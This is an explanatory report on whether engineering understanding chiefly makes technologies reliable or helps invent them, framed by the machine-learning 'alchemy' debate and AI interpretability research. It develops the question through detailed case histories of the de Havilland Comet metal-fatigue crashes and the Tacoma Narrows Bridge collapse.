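# Does engineering understanding mainly make technologies reliable, or does it help invent them?

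## The claim, and what would count for or against it

Engineering understanding is knowledge of why a device behaves as it does. Historians, economists and engineers have long argued over what it contributes to technology. Some hold that theory comes first and makes new devices possible. Others hold that makers usually get a device working by trial and error, and that the explanation comes later and mostly helps keep the device from failing. The question now matters to funders, who pay for research into how artificial intelligence (AI) systems work inside, partly in the hope that this knowledge will make the systems safer.

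AI researchers had a version of this argument in December 2017 at NIPS, a leading yearly conference on machine learning (the building of programs that learn from data). Ali Rahimi of Google, accepting an award for an older paper he had written with Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, told the audience that their field had become alchemy. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reports the comparison as both praise and criticism, since alchemists discovered metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines but also believed that they could turn base metals into gold. In a passage quoted in *Google AI Expert*, a Live Science article, Rahimi said alchemy was fine for photo-sharing. He worried about its use in software that governs health care and shapes civic debate.

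In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) explained that the pair wanted more controlled experiments like those physicists run, without slowing invention. Several of their examples concerned fragility. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts a model's numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. In two cases, changing only the order in which the software added up numbers led gradient descent to a very different solution. Recht conceded that a third case from the talk was an ordinary software bug. The pair also cited batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a model during training. They said that it worked amazingly well and that they did not understand it.

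Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, answered the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and wrong, and wrote that engineering artifacts have "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding". He gave five examples: the lens and telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the airplane before aerodynamics, radio and data communication before information theory, and the computer before computer science. Each example needs checking, and LeCun himself later softened his claim about the airplane.

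He also explained the pattern by saying that theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena, and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance. He complained that researchers had dropped neural networks (models built from many simple connected units, whose connection strengths change during training) for more than ten years because nobody could guarantee that the training would settle on a solution, even though the networks worked well in practice. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light while knowing that they were somewhere else. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* replied that someone who wants to understand the terrain rather than find the keys does well to start where the light is.

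LeCun's reason implies, though he did not draw this conclusion, that the date of a theory is weak evidence about its use. Disasters give phenomena practical importance, just as new machines do. If theorists study what has become practically important, a good deal of theory will date from just after famous accidents, whatever it later turns out to be good for.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

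LeCun's statement was about order in time. Anyone who wants to treat understanding as a safety measure needs more than that, and it is easy to slide from one of these claims to the next:

- The timing claim: understanding usually comes after invention.
- The function claim: when understanding comes, its main use is to make the technology reliable, rather than to extend what the technology can do.
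- The marginal-value claim: one more unit of understanding, gained today, yields more safety than capability.

LeCun's view shows that the timing claim does not imply the function claim. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *Deep Learning* (2019), the programme of a one-day meeting on the alchemy dispute, he repeated his list and added that trial and error is a legitimate but inefficient method, and that a theoretical underpinning "would greatly accelerate progress". On his account, theory arrives late and then speeds up invention. Recht came closer to the function claim. Interviewed for Hutson's *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?*, a 2018 *Science* article that Awesome Capital (2018) reposted, he linked studying failure points to reliable systems and pushing frontiers to more impressive ones, and he thought the field needed both.

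In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind writes that reliable technology in the traditional sciences typically emerges from theoretical understanding, and that AI departs from this pattern. LeCun thinks technology usually comes before theory and that AI is typical. But Nguyen's statement is about reliable technology, while LeCun's doesn't mention reliability. Both are right if crude versions of a machine come before the theory and dependable versions come after it, which is the function claim.

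Even if the timing claim and the function claim are both true, the marginal-value claim can be false, because the function claim concerns totals and the marginal-value claim concerns the next step. Suppose *S*(*u*) is the safety, and *C*(*u*) the capability, that a technology gains from an amount of understanding *u*, both in some common unit of value. (Reliability and safety are different things, as defined below, but for now all reliability gains count as safety.) The function claim is that *S*(*u*) > *C*(*u*) at today's level of *u*. The marginal-value claim is that *S*′(*u*) > *C*′(*u*), where the prime marks the gain from a little more understanding. Theory might have been worth 80 in safety and 20 in capability so far, while the next piece of it adds 1 in safety and 3 in capability.

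The next advance in a field's theory may serve a different purpose from most earlier ones. For example, bridge-building theory may so far have served almost entirely to prevent collapses. Once collapses are rare, a better calculation saves few lives, but it may let a builder cross a wider river with less steel. Conversely, if a field's theory has mostly helped invention, but the field now makes products that nobody can explain, the next discovery may do more for safety.

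A funder deciding where to put the next grant needs the marginal-value claim. Historical evidence mostly shows the order in which things happened and their total effects, so using it to support that claim requires an argument about how today's case resembles the past ones.

### Understanding, reliability and safety

Understanding a device means knowing enough to predict its behaviour in conditions that nobody has tried. A good story about the device is not enough. Knowledge can meet this standard to different degrees, and this report distinguishes three grades.

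A craft rule tells a maker what to do without explaining why it works. James Hargreaves built the spinning jenny, a breakthrough of the British Industrial Revolution, through small mechanical improvements that, according to Econlib, did not rest on broader scientific principles. Such knowledge works well in situations the maker has experienced, but it gives him little warning of what could go wrong in new ones.

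A measured regularity relates quantities without explaining why they are related. Nguyen's example from AI is that more computing power tends to improve performance. He adds that such regularities hold only in closely related settings. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss models that predict accurately and much faster than a detailed simulation, but need not explain anything.

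A theory of the mechanism identifies what produces the behaviour, and it applies to the widest range of cases. LeCun points out that people predicted the planets' positions quite well for centuries before they saw that the Earth also circles the Sun, which made the reason for the planets' occasional backward motion obvious. The theory of gravity then covered far more than planets. As Nguyen says, the same gravity acts at the Earth's surface and holds the Moon in its orbit. A table of planetary positions would be no help with a rocket. Such a theory need not be simple. LeCun warned Rahimi that neural networks might never yield simple theorems, just as the equations of fluid flow have no general solution that anyone can write down.

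The grade of understanding we choose to count can determine, before we look at any evidence, whether understanding or invention came first. LeCun says the steam engine came before thermodynamics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025* (2025) lists the steam engine among machines that people improved with the help of the science of their day. Both can be true, because a maker may have useful measurements, and even a partial theory, long before anyone has the full theory.

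Capability is what a technology can do at all, or how far engineers can push its performance. Reliability is the probability that a device does its job for a stated time in stated conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. People often confuse reliability with safety, but a table saw can have one without the other. A saw that starts every time and cuts straight for thirty years is very reliable, but it can still cut off a thumb. Adding a brake that stops the blade when it touches skin makes the saw safer, but also less reliable if damp wood sometimes sets off the brake. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, similarly distinguishes whether a system performs its intended function from whether it causes unintended harm.

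Safety assurance means giving justified confidence, before use, that a system will not cause unacceptable harm. A system can be safe without anyone having grounds for saying so. Understanding can therefore add to assurance without changing the device, as when an engineer works out why a structure will hold. This matters for the function claim because a historian who looks only for altered designs will miss that kind of contribution.

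### What interpretability is

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings. Developers make a modern AI model by designing a training process and running it on large amounts of data, rather than by designing the model part by part, as an engineer designs a gearbox. The result is a neural network, made up of millions to trillions of numbers, that can do things nobody wrote instructions for. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers can produce these abilities without understanding the mechanisms behind them, and almost always do. They usually check a model by behavioural testing, which judges it only by its outputs for chosen inputs. Such tests can miss what a model relies on. In one of the review's examples, image models identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding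 them up. Such a model would keep scoring well on more photographs of anglers with their catch, but somebody who knew what it relied on could predict trouble with a fish in the sea. To find out what a network relies on, researchers break it into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. Sharkey and colleagues count knowledge of the mechanisms as understanding when it lets people predict the network's behaviour or reach other practical goals. Those goals include improved network design, so their definition already covers making models more capable.

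Hutson distinguishes Rahimi's "alchemy" from the "black box" problem, though Synced's report treated them as the same. Alchemy is ignorance of why the methods for building models work. The black-box problem, which interpretability addresses, is the difficulty of explaining how a particular AI reached its conclusions. A metallurgist may know why a furnace process yields good steel and still not know what is wrong inside a particular beam. So even if history proved Rahimi right about methods, the case for interpretability would need a further argument.

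### Four questions for each case

Old cases bear on the three claims only if everyone puts the same questions to them. These four do most of the work:

1. What was known before the failure? If the relevant theory already existed, the accident is no argument for more research. It is an argument for using what research had produced.
2. Who knew it? Knowledge in a journal, or in a neighbouring profession, does not protect anyone if the designer has never met it. Where that was the trouble, training or regulation might have done more good than discovery.
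3. Did the first remedy come from theory or from testing? Engineers can often stiffen, thicken or withdraw a device long before they can explain why it broke. If they did, theory cannot take the credit for the first gain in safety, though it may deserve credit for later ones.
4. What did the new knowledge later make possible? A theory that began as the explanation of an accident may end as the means of building something lighter, faster or larger. A history that stops at the repair will overlook this, and so will overstate the function claim.

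Accident investigators can often establish from wreckage, drawings and witnesses what people knew and when, but not how common a given kind of ignorance is, because an inquiry opens only after something has gone wrong. Surveys of many failures provide those frequencies, but they have to assign each case to a category such as ignorance or carelessness, even when the case does not fit neatly.

Comparative history tests the timing claim by establishing the order of events. Its weak point is the choice of cases. LeCun chose his five to illustrate a pattern, and five examples that agree do not show that something happens almost always. Showing that would require choosing the cases before knowing whether each one fits the pattern.

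Researchers can also look for quantitative evidence about invention. The economic historian Joel Mokyr has argued that modern growth began when theoretical and applied knowledge started to contribute to each other. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (Koschnick, 2025) uses measures drawn from texts to estimate how spillovers between the two kinds of knowledge affected innovation in England from 1600 to 1800. It offers what Koschnick describes as the first quantitative evidence on Mokyr's argument. Work like this can show whether theory contributed to invention across a whole economy, which no single case can. But it may miss craft rules that were never written down.

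Reliability theory, the mathematics of how often things fail, bears on how much confidence a run of successful tests can justify when nobody understands the device. The most direct evidence on the marginal-value claim for AI is the short record of interpretability research.

All the historical evidence suffers from a selection problem. People remember disasters, but when a calculation persuades a designer to drop a bad idea, there is no failure to investigate. Nuclear weapons are a rare exception, because accidents have visibly tested the precautions. Leveson (2020) describes three principles that designers have used against accidental detonation: isolation (keeping stray energy away from the parts that set off the bomb), incompatibility (making the arming signal unlike anything that could arise by chance) and inoperability (making sure that a damaged bomb cannot detonate). American bombers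 carrying nuclear weapons crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968, and neither accident caused a nuclear explosion. It is hard to say how much credit the principles deserve, because nobody can repeat the crashes with bombs designed less safely.

The bias runs in both directions. Leaving out averted failures makes theory look less useful for safety than it was. But a historian who starts from famous disasters will keep finding new knowledge applied to safety, because that is where he looked, while the same knowledge may have improved thousands of ordinary designs that nobody wrote about. The best partial remedy is to search design records, rather than accident reports, for designs that engineers changed on theoretical grounds before anything broke.

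## The Comet crashes and the science of metal fatigue

The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner. In 1954, two Comets broke up in the air within three months of each other because of metal fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads that are each too small to break the part at once. Engineers had already been studying fatigue for a century, although writers often say the science began with the Comet crashes. De Havilland had also tested the Comet's cabin for fatigue, but the test result was wrong.

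### What engineers knew before 1954

Railways made fatigue an urgent problem. Axles that had carried the same loads for years would snap without warning, and many engineers believed that vibration had turned the iron brittle. In 1843 the Scottish engineer William Rankine used broken axles to argue that cracks had started at the sharp shoulder where the axle narrowed, then grown inwards. He recommended a smooth curve at the shoulder, a craft rule that also works well for aeroplane windows.

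In the 1850s and 1860s August Wöhler, a Prussian railway engineer, measured metal fatigue by loading axles and metal bars repeatedly until they broke. He found that the number of loadings a piece survives depends on how much the stress in it (the force per unit area) varies. Engineers plot such results as a stress-life curve. For steel the curve flattens out, so below a certain stress the metal seems to last indefinitely. Aluminium alloys generally have no such limit.

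A real part meets a mixture of large and small loads. In 1945 Milton Miner, an engineer at Douglas Aircraft, published a rule for adding them up, which Arvid Palmgren had proposed earlier for ball bearings. If a part would survive *N*₁ cycles at one stress and has undergone *n*₁ of them, it has used up the fraction *n*₁/*N*₁ of its life. It breaks when the fractions for all the stress levels add up to 1:

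*n*₁/*N*₁ + *n*₂/*N*₂ + … = 1

A part might last 100,000 cycles at a low stress or 10,000 at a high one. After 20,000 of the low cycles, it has used a fifth of its life, so it can take 8,000 of the high ones. Under the rule, every load adds damage, and the order of the loads makes no difference. But a heavy load early on can make a part last longer, and this effect helped to mislead de Havilland.

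Fatigue had also brought down aircraft. In January 1945 a Stinson airliner lost a wing over Victoria, Australia, killing all ten people aboard, and investigators found a fatigue crack in the wing's main spar. Between 1949 and 1951 designers in general came to accept that an airframe has a limited life, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). Makers began to test wings under repeated loads, and de Havilland tested the Comet's wings this way. Fatigue seemed a smaller risk in cabins, because gusts bend a wing many times in one flight, while the cabin pressure normally rises and falls once.

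### A light cabin at high altitude

To carry a paying load over a useful distance, the Comet had to be light and cruise above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners of the day. Its skin was less than a millimetre thick. At cruising height, cabin pressure was 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi) higher than the pressure outside, a difference about 50 per cent greater than usual. Engineers call this working difference *P*.

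British rules required a cabin to show no permanent deformation at 1⅓*P*, where *P* was the working pressure, and allowed its material to reach breaking strength at 2*P*. De Havilland exceeded these requirements by designing for 2½*P* and testing two large cabin sections to 2*P*. The firm and the Air Registration Board, which vetted British civil aircraft, believed that a cabin undamaged at 2*P* would not fail from fatigue at *P*. This rule of thumb ignored the number of flights. Wöhler had shown that fatigue depends on the stress at the worst spot and how often it recurs, and surviving a few large loads reveals little about either.

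In 1952 and 1953 the authorities drafted fatigue requirements for cabins. De Havilland responded in July 1953 by taking the front cabin section already used for the strength tests and applying the pressure *P* about 16,000 more times. The skin failed from fatigue at the corner of a window in September, after a total of 18,000 applications. The margin looked ample, because De Havilland wanted the aircraft to last 10,000 flights and no Comet had made more than about 800 by July.

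On 10 January 1954 the Comet G-ALYP, which had opened the world's first jet passenger service, broke up near Elba while climbing out of Rome. All 35 people aboard died. The British airline BOAC suspended its Comet services, and a committee from the airline, the makers and the Board reviewed the possible causes. The committee thought fire was the most likely, but it also took wing fatigue seriously because cracks had just appeared in the wing of a prototype under test. The engineers made many changes, including adding steel plates around the turbines, even though these had never shed a blade. The Board's chairman said the changes covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested". The engineers didn't change the cabin's main structure, because it had withstood 18,000 test cycles and seemed safe.

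The Comet resumed passenger flights on 23 March. Sixteen days later, G-ALYY broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. The engineers had tried to make the Comet safer without knowing why it had failed, and their changes did not address the cause.

### What the water tank showed

The government then asked the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), its laboratory at Farnborough, to investigate. The RAE's director, Sir Arnold Hall, had a third Comet, G-ALYU, put in a tank of water. His staff also filled the cabin with water, then pumped more in to raise the pressure. Because water hardly compresses, a burst cabin would tear without being destroyed, whereas a burst with air would have matched the explosion of a 500-pound bomb. Each pressure cycle represented one flight, and jacks bent the wings to imitate gusts. About every thousand cycles, the staff raised the pressure to 1⅓*P*.

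G-ALYU had made 1,230 pressurised flights. After about 1,830 more pressure cycles in the water tank, the cabin split from the corner of an escape hatch. Algae in the water had stained part of the broken surface, which showed that the crack had been open for several cycles before it spread rapidly. The head of the RAE's structures department thought that 3,060 cycles in the tank might equal only 2,500 in service, since the test left out vibration and the jolts of landing.

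Staff then fixed strain gauges, which measure how far metal stretches, near the corners of the openings. They estimated that the stress at the edge was about 43,000 psi under normal pressure. The alloy broke at about 65,000 psi. De Havilland had calculated a stress of 28,000 psi, which was consistent with the new estimate because it was an average over two or three inches of skin. But a crack starts where the stress is highest, and the average did not show how high that was.

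| Aircraft or section | Pressurised flights in service | Test cycles | Where the crack began |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-ALYP, lost near Elba | 1,290 | none | Probably a bolt hole at the corner of an aerial window in the roof |
| G-ALYY, lost near Naples | 900 | none | Unknown: most of the wreckage lay too deep to recover |
| G-ALYU, RAE tank test, 1954 | 1,230 | about 1,830 | Corner of the left forward escape hatch |
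| G-ALYR, later RAE tank test | 747 | about 10,570 | Rivet holes at the corners of windows and hatches |
| De Havilland's front cabin section, 1953 | none | about 18,000 | A small defect at the corner of a window |

The tank test showed that fatigue was possible, but the investigators needed the wreckage to show that it had happened. Paint marks from the cabin ran across G-ALYP's wings in a pattern that could only have formed while the wings were whole, so the cabin had burst before the wings broke. In August an Italian fishing boat trawled up a piece of the cabin roof containing two windows that covered radio aerials. The fracture had started there, and experts found signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole.

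Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, had some doubts. He thought it improbable that two aircraft would both fail at around 1,000 cycles if 3,060 was a typical life. The RAE replied that identical structures under high stress vary in life by at least nine to one, and these three results spanned little more than three to one. The court accepted fatigue for G-ALYP, partly because nobody could name another cause that fitted. For G-ALYY, the case for fatigue rests mainly on the similarity of the two accidents.

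A fourth Comet had broken up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta in May 1953. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, counts this crash among the fatigue failures in one passage of *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, but also notes that the official cause has always been the storm.

Neither of the two aircraft whose failures the RAE could trace had split from an ordinary passenger window, although the popular story blames square passenger windows. The windows were rectangles, 16.6 inches wide and 14 high, with corners rounded to a radius of 3 inches, according to *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962).

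The story is still partly true, because an opening in a stretched skin concentrates stress around its corners, and sharper corners concentrate it more. Atkinson and colleagues tested another retired Comet, G-ALYR, and found two to three times as much stress at the corners of the openings as elsewhere in the fuselage. Nine of its windows eventually cracked, at sixteen corners in all. Every crack began at a rivet hole rather than at the edge of an opening, where the general stress was highest. The holes were countersunk, or widened at the top so that the rivet heads would lie flush, and this left a sharp rim that might triple the stress locally. The rivets held reinforcement around the openings, so adding the reinforcement also created weak points.

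G-ALYR's aerial windows had no cracks after 11,319 cycles, nearly nine times as many as G-ALYP had flown, though the test applied only pressure loads. This suggests that something was wrong with G-ALYP in particular. In the lecture *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters*, Withey (2019) examined a replica of G-ALYP's fracture surface and identified a probable starter crack, about 1.5 mm long, at the bolt hole. High stress made the whole fleet vulnerable, and small defects helped determine which aircraft failed first.

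### Why the makers' test misled them

De Havilland's section had lasted about six times as long as G-ALYU. The main suspect was the earlier strength test, in which the firm had twice loaded the same section to 2*P*. The overload works like this:

1. At the worst point of a window corner, the stress under *P* was about 43,000 psi. Under 2*P* it would have been 86,000 if the metal had behaved like a spring, and the alloy breaks at 65,000.
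2. The corner did not break, because the alloy stretches before it tears. A small patch stretched permanently and the metal around it took more of the load.
3. When the pressure came off, the surrounding skin sprang back to its old size. The stretched patch no longer fitted, so the skin squeezed it.
4. Every later pressurisation had to undo this squeeze before it could pull the patch apart. Suppose the squeeze was 20,000 psi (a figure chosen for illustration). The stress would then run from −20,000 to 23,000 on each flight, instead of from 0 to 43,000. Cracks grow mainly while something pulls them open, so they would grow far more slowly.

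The airliners never got this benefit because nobody had pressurised them above 1⅓*P*. The firm had counted its test cycles correctly, but the cabin it tested differed from every cabin in service.

The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report calls the overload only "a partial explanation", and the test was unrepresentative in other ways. The section ended in a stiff bulkhead close to the windows that mattered, which may have changed the stresses around them. Testing one specimen also could not show how much fatigue life varied between cabins, and the test left out the other loads of flight. The later test on G-ALYR, under pressure alone, indicates how much those loads may matter. Its first failure took about twice as many cycles as G-ALYU's, and its cracks grew about a quarter as fast. The FAA notes that from July 1956 British rules required a repeated-loading test on a complete cabin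 that had not been through strength tests.

De Havilland could have known some of this before the accidents. Engineers already knew that overloading a part could make it resist fatigue, and had sometimes done it deliberately. Robert Harper, the firm's chief structural engineer, told the inquiry that he had been aware of the possibility, but thought the test covered the aircraft's life so amply that it did not matter. Nobody could have told him how large the effect was. After the accidents, Hall checked the measured stress at the corners against existing theoretical solutions, which supported it. The court concluded that designers could benefit from wider use of such calculations. It still cleared de Havilland, which had followed what was then regarded as good practice and had sensibly preferred testing to calculation, which it distrusted.

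The theory of stress around openings existed before the accidents, and the warning about overloads had reached the right person. Both facts make the Comet a weaker argument for new research. Measuring the strain at the edge of a window with a gauge in 1950 might have done more to protect the passengers than another decade of research in metallurgy.

### The crack-growth law

The theory that most people now associate with the Comet came later. Withey dates it to 1963, when Paul Paris and Fazil Erdogan proposed a way to predict how fast a fatigue crack grows:

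d*a*/d*N* = *C*(Δ*K*)^*m*, with Δ*K* = *Y*Δσ√(π*a*)

Here *a* is the length of the crack and *N* the number of load cycles, so d*a*/d*N* is the growth per cycle. Δσ is the swing in stress during each cycle, and *Y* is a number that depends on the shape of the part and the crack. Together they give Δ*K*, which measures how severely each cycle strains the crack tip. *C* and *m* vary with the material, and engineers have to find them by experiment. The law therefore comes from measurement, though it rests on a theory of the stress around a crack.

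To find how long a crack takes to grow from a starting length *a*₀ to a dangerous length *a*_c, add up the cycles needed for each small step. If *m* = 4, and *Y* and Δσ stay constant, the sum is

*N* = (1/*a*₀ − 1/*a*_c) / (*C Y*⁴ π² Δσ⁴)

Life falls with the fourth power of stress, so doubling the stress divides the life by 2⁴, or 16. A crack that would have needed 16,000 flights to become dangerous needs only 1,000. (The true loss is slightly greater, because a shorter crack is already dangerous under a higher stress.) The life of de Havilland's test section was also about 16 times that of the lost airliners. If the overload had roughly halved the effective stress at the corners, it could explain the whole difference, but nobody measured that stress before the test.

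The formula also shows that a crack gives little warning, because it stays short for most of the metal's life. If it starts at 1 mm and becomes dangerous at 100 mm, half the life is over by the time it reaches 2 mm, and about nine-tenths by 10 mm. Atkinson and colleagues had already seen this pattern on G-ALYR, where about 90 per cent of the life was over by the time a crack was a quarter of an inch long. They found cracks that small only because they knew where to look and had stripped the paint.

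Withey took crack growth rates from the old tank tests, obtained an exponent of about 5, and calculated that G-ALYP should have lasted 1,272 flights, close to the 1,290 it had made. The match shows that the law can account for the accident, but it is too close to accept without question. Cabins built to the same drawings can differ ninefold in life, and Withey knew the answer beforehand. Hindsight also lets an analyst choose the right bolt hole, when nobody in 1953 would have known that the dangerous crack was there.

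### From safe-life to damage tolerance

The redesigned Comet 4 carried passengers across the Atlantic in October 1958, five years before the crack-growth law. Its makers had promised a thicker skin, stronger windows and repeated-loading tests, all based on the tank tests and strain-gauge measurements. The first successful remedy therefore came from testing, helped by stress calculations that were already available. Changes to the general rules of design took longer, and each was prompted by an accident.

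Before the Comet, designers used a safe-life approach. They estimated how long a structure would last without significant cracks and retired it before then. The Comet crashes showed that cracks could appear much earlier than estimated. Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2016) explain in *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* that a life short enough to be certainly safe would often have been too short to be profitable. In the late 1950s, airliner makers therefore adopted fail-safe design. A fail-safe structure should still last without cracking, but if one member breaks, others must carry the load until an inspector finds the damage.

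Makers could check this by cutting a structure and seeing whether it held. *Threats to Aircraft Structural Safety* (Tiffany, Gallagher and Babish, 2010) describes tests in which a blade was driven into a Boeing 737 fuselage and wedges into a DC-8 fuselage. Such tests don't require a law of crack growth, but to set inspection dates, a designer needs some estimate of how fast cracks spread.

Even lessons that needed no theory, such as the need for fatigue tests, were slow to spread. The US Air Force had accepted its B-47 bomber on the basis of static tests, without testing it for fatigue. In March and April 1958, four years after the Comet accidents, it lost four B-47s to fatigue, two of them after fewer than 1,300 flying hours. Mechanics inspected the fleet and, within about a year, reworked more than 1,600 aircraft by drilling out suspect bolt holes and fitting larger bolts. The Air Force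 then made fatigue tests part of a permanent programme, but it still relied on safe lives, which are limits on how long an aircraft can fly before fatigue is expected to make it unsafe.

On 22 December 1969 an F-111, a fighter-bomber with pivoting wings, lost its left wing after only 107 flight hours, while under less than half the load it was designed for. Investigators found a manufacturing flaw 23 mm long in a steel plate at the wing's pivot. The flaw had grown only a little before the plate snapped. Testing a sample aircraft for several lifetimes, as the Air Force now did, could not have prevented this, because the sample did not contain the flaw.

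The Air Force responded with damage tolerance, which it made mandatory in 1974. Designers had to assume that cracks were present from the first day and show that none would become dangerous before somebody found it. For one class of structure, for example, they had to assume a 1.27 mm crack at a bolt hole. If inspectors could reach the part, the crack had to stay below the size that would cause failure for two inspection periods. If they could not, it had to stay below that size for two design lives. Applying this rule requires calculating crack growth, so this remedy did depend on fracture mechanics, the theory of how cracks grow and when they cause sudden failure.

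Fracture mechanics also gave overload tests a new use. Since inspectors might miss another flaw in the F-111's steel parts, the Air Force periodically cooled whole aircraft to about −40°C and loaded them. Engineers could calculate the largest crack that the steel could contain without breaking under that load. An aircraft that passed could have no larger crack, and they could then calculate how fast such a crack would grow and how long the aircraft could safely fly before the next test. The Comets had passed overload tests too, but in 1954 nobody could calculate from a pass how many more flights would be safe. G-ALYY withstood 1⅓*P* on 15 February 1954 and broke up less than eight weeks later.

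The next accident exposed a different gap in engineers' knowledge. On 14 May 1977, a Boeing 707 freighter flown by Dan-Air lost half its tailplane (the small rear wing) on the approach to Lusaka. It had flown 47,621 hours, against a design goal of 60,000. The tailplane was supposed to be fail-safe, but the designers had not anticipated a crack in the part where it began, or the landing-run loads that contributed to it. The recommended inspection took less than half an hour and could not have revealed a partial break in that part. Once the part broke completely, the rest of the structure could not hold long enough for anyone to notice the break. Boeing had stiffened this version of the tailplane with stainless steel and, as the rules then allowed, had not repeated the full-scale fatigue test. A test after the accident reproduced the failure.

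Wanhill and colleagues conclude from the Dan-Air crash that makers must test full-size structures, measure the real loads and ensure that inspectors can find the damage. Authorities also ordered extra inspections for ageing aircraft, but the problem of ageing returned in 1988 with Aloha Airlines Flight 243. Fracture theory could help to time the inspections, but it could not have supplied the missing load data. The theory is also weakest for very small cracks, and in some cabin joints up to three-quarters of the life passed before cracks began to grow in a regular way.

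### Longer lives and lighter structures

The court of inquiry already saw fatigue research as more than a safety measure. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report recommends further study of cabin fatigue so that designers can achieve "the lightest possible safe structure". Adding metal can make up for a poor understanding of fatigue, but the extra weight reduces payload. Thicker skin around the windows made the first Comets safe to fly, but according to Withey it also made them too heavy to earn money as airliners.

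The crack-growth formula shows how knowledge can replace some of that metal. With *m* = 4, an inspection method that finds cracks half as long roughly doubles the time left before a crack becomes dangerous. An airline can keep the extra safety or inspect half as often. A designer can instead allow about 19 per cent more stress, which brings the time back to its original length. In a pressurised cabin the stress rises as the skin gets thinner, so the skin could be about 16 per cent thinner with the same margin of safety, provided nothing else required the thickness.

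The weight designers saved this way is harder to establish. The FAA points out that fail-safe structures are often heavier because they carry spare members. The gain in working life is clearer. De Havilland hoped a Comet would last ten years, while Nimrods, which were descended from the Comet, were still flying about sixty years after the first Comet flew. Inspection and repair could keep a cracked airframe in service when a strict safe-life rule would have required scrapping it.

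The history of fatigue research counts against a strong form of the claim that understanding mainly makes technologies reliable. The research began as a response to breakages, got its largest push from fatal accidents, and did make flying safer. But engineers use the same equations to schedule the next inspection and to work out the thinnest skin that will last until then. The Air Force's 1974 rules specified the size of crack that designers had to assume, and let them save weight on any structure that could survive it.

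## The Tacoma Narrows collapse and the aerodynamics of bridges

Leon Moisseiff, the New York consultant who shaped the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, relied on a calculation that was correct for what it covered, whereas De Havilland distrusted stress calculations and relied on a test. Moisseiff's suspension bridge in Washington State opened on 1 July 1940 and fell into Puget Sound on 7 November in a wind of about 42 miles per hour (mph), although the design allowed for 120 mph.

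### How a theory made bridges thinner

The deck of a suspension bridge hangs from cables. A lorry pulls the cables down where it stands and they rise elsewhere, so the deck bends. Builders therefore ran stiff girders or trusses (open steel frameworks) along the deck to spread the load. Moisseiff used deflection theory, which accounts for how a cable pulled tight by a heavy deck resists changes of shape, much as a washing line hung with wet blankets hardly moves when a bird lands on it. Cheruku (2018) explains in *Revisiting the Galloping Gertie* that the theory led Moisseiff to conclude that deep trusses would add little to the stiffness that the bridge's own weight provided.

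The size of the effect is easy to estimate. If the deck bends into waves of length λ, the resistance of the girders compared with that of the cables is

girders / cables = *EI*(2π/λ)² / *H*

where *EI* measures how stiff the girders are and *H* is the pull in the cables. Song, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, simulated the disaster using an *EI* of about 3.15 × 10¹⁰ newton square metres and an *H* of about 1.17 × 10⁸ newtons for the two cables together. For a single wave filling the 853-metre main span, the ratio is about 0.015. The girders supplied 1.5 per cent as much resistance as the cables, and girders ten times as stiff would still have supplied only 15 per cent. Anyone who worried only about traffic had good reason to save the steel.

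Clark Eldridge's earlier design called for trusses 25 feet deep, at a cost of $11 million. Moisseiff replaced them with solid plate girders 8 feet deep, and the price fell to $6.4 million. The main span was 2,800 feet long and only 39 feet wide, which made it 72 times as long as it was wide and 350 times as long as its girders were deep. At the Golden Gate Bridge those ratios were 47 and 168, and each foot of the centre span weighed about three and a half times as much as at Tacoma Narrows.

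Deflection theory had let engineers build more for the same money. It was right about traffic, and engineers still use it. But deep, heavy trusses had also been protecting bridges from the wind, and engineers had no reason to notice this when their calculations dealt with steady loads. Those calculations also didn't reveal the danger of twisting. In the structural model that Song and colleagues use, the deck itself supplied about a ten-thousandth as much resistance to twisting as the cables did.

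### From galloping to twisting

Workers felt the deck moving up and down before they had finished it, and the bridge soon became known as Galloping Gertie. The owners hired Burt Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, to study the motion and stop it. Observers recorded waves with an amplitude of 48 inches in winds of only 3 to 4 mph, yet on other days the deck stayed still in winds of up to 35 mph. Engineers tied the girders down, ran stays from the cables to the deck and fitted hydraulic dampers, with little success. Farquharson then tested models in a wind tunnel and recommended rounded shields to streamline the girders. The Washington Toll Bridge Authority approved the shields in early November, but the bridge collapsed before they could be fitted.

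On the morning of 7 November the centre span was moving up and down in about five waves, at 36 to 38 cycles a minute. Just after ten o'clock the motion suddenly changed to a twist about the deck's centre line, with the two halves of the span tilting in opposite directions by as much as 45 degrees. According to *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* (Olson, Wolf and Hook, 2015), Farquharson timed the last oscillations with a stopwatch at 12 cycles a minute. A 600-foot section fell at 11:02, and almost all the rest of the centre span followed about six minutes later. The only death was that of a dog left in an abandoned car.

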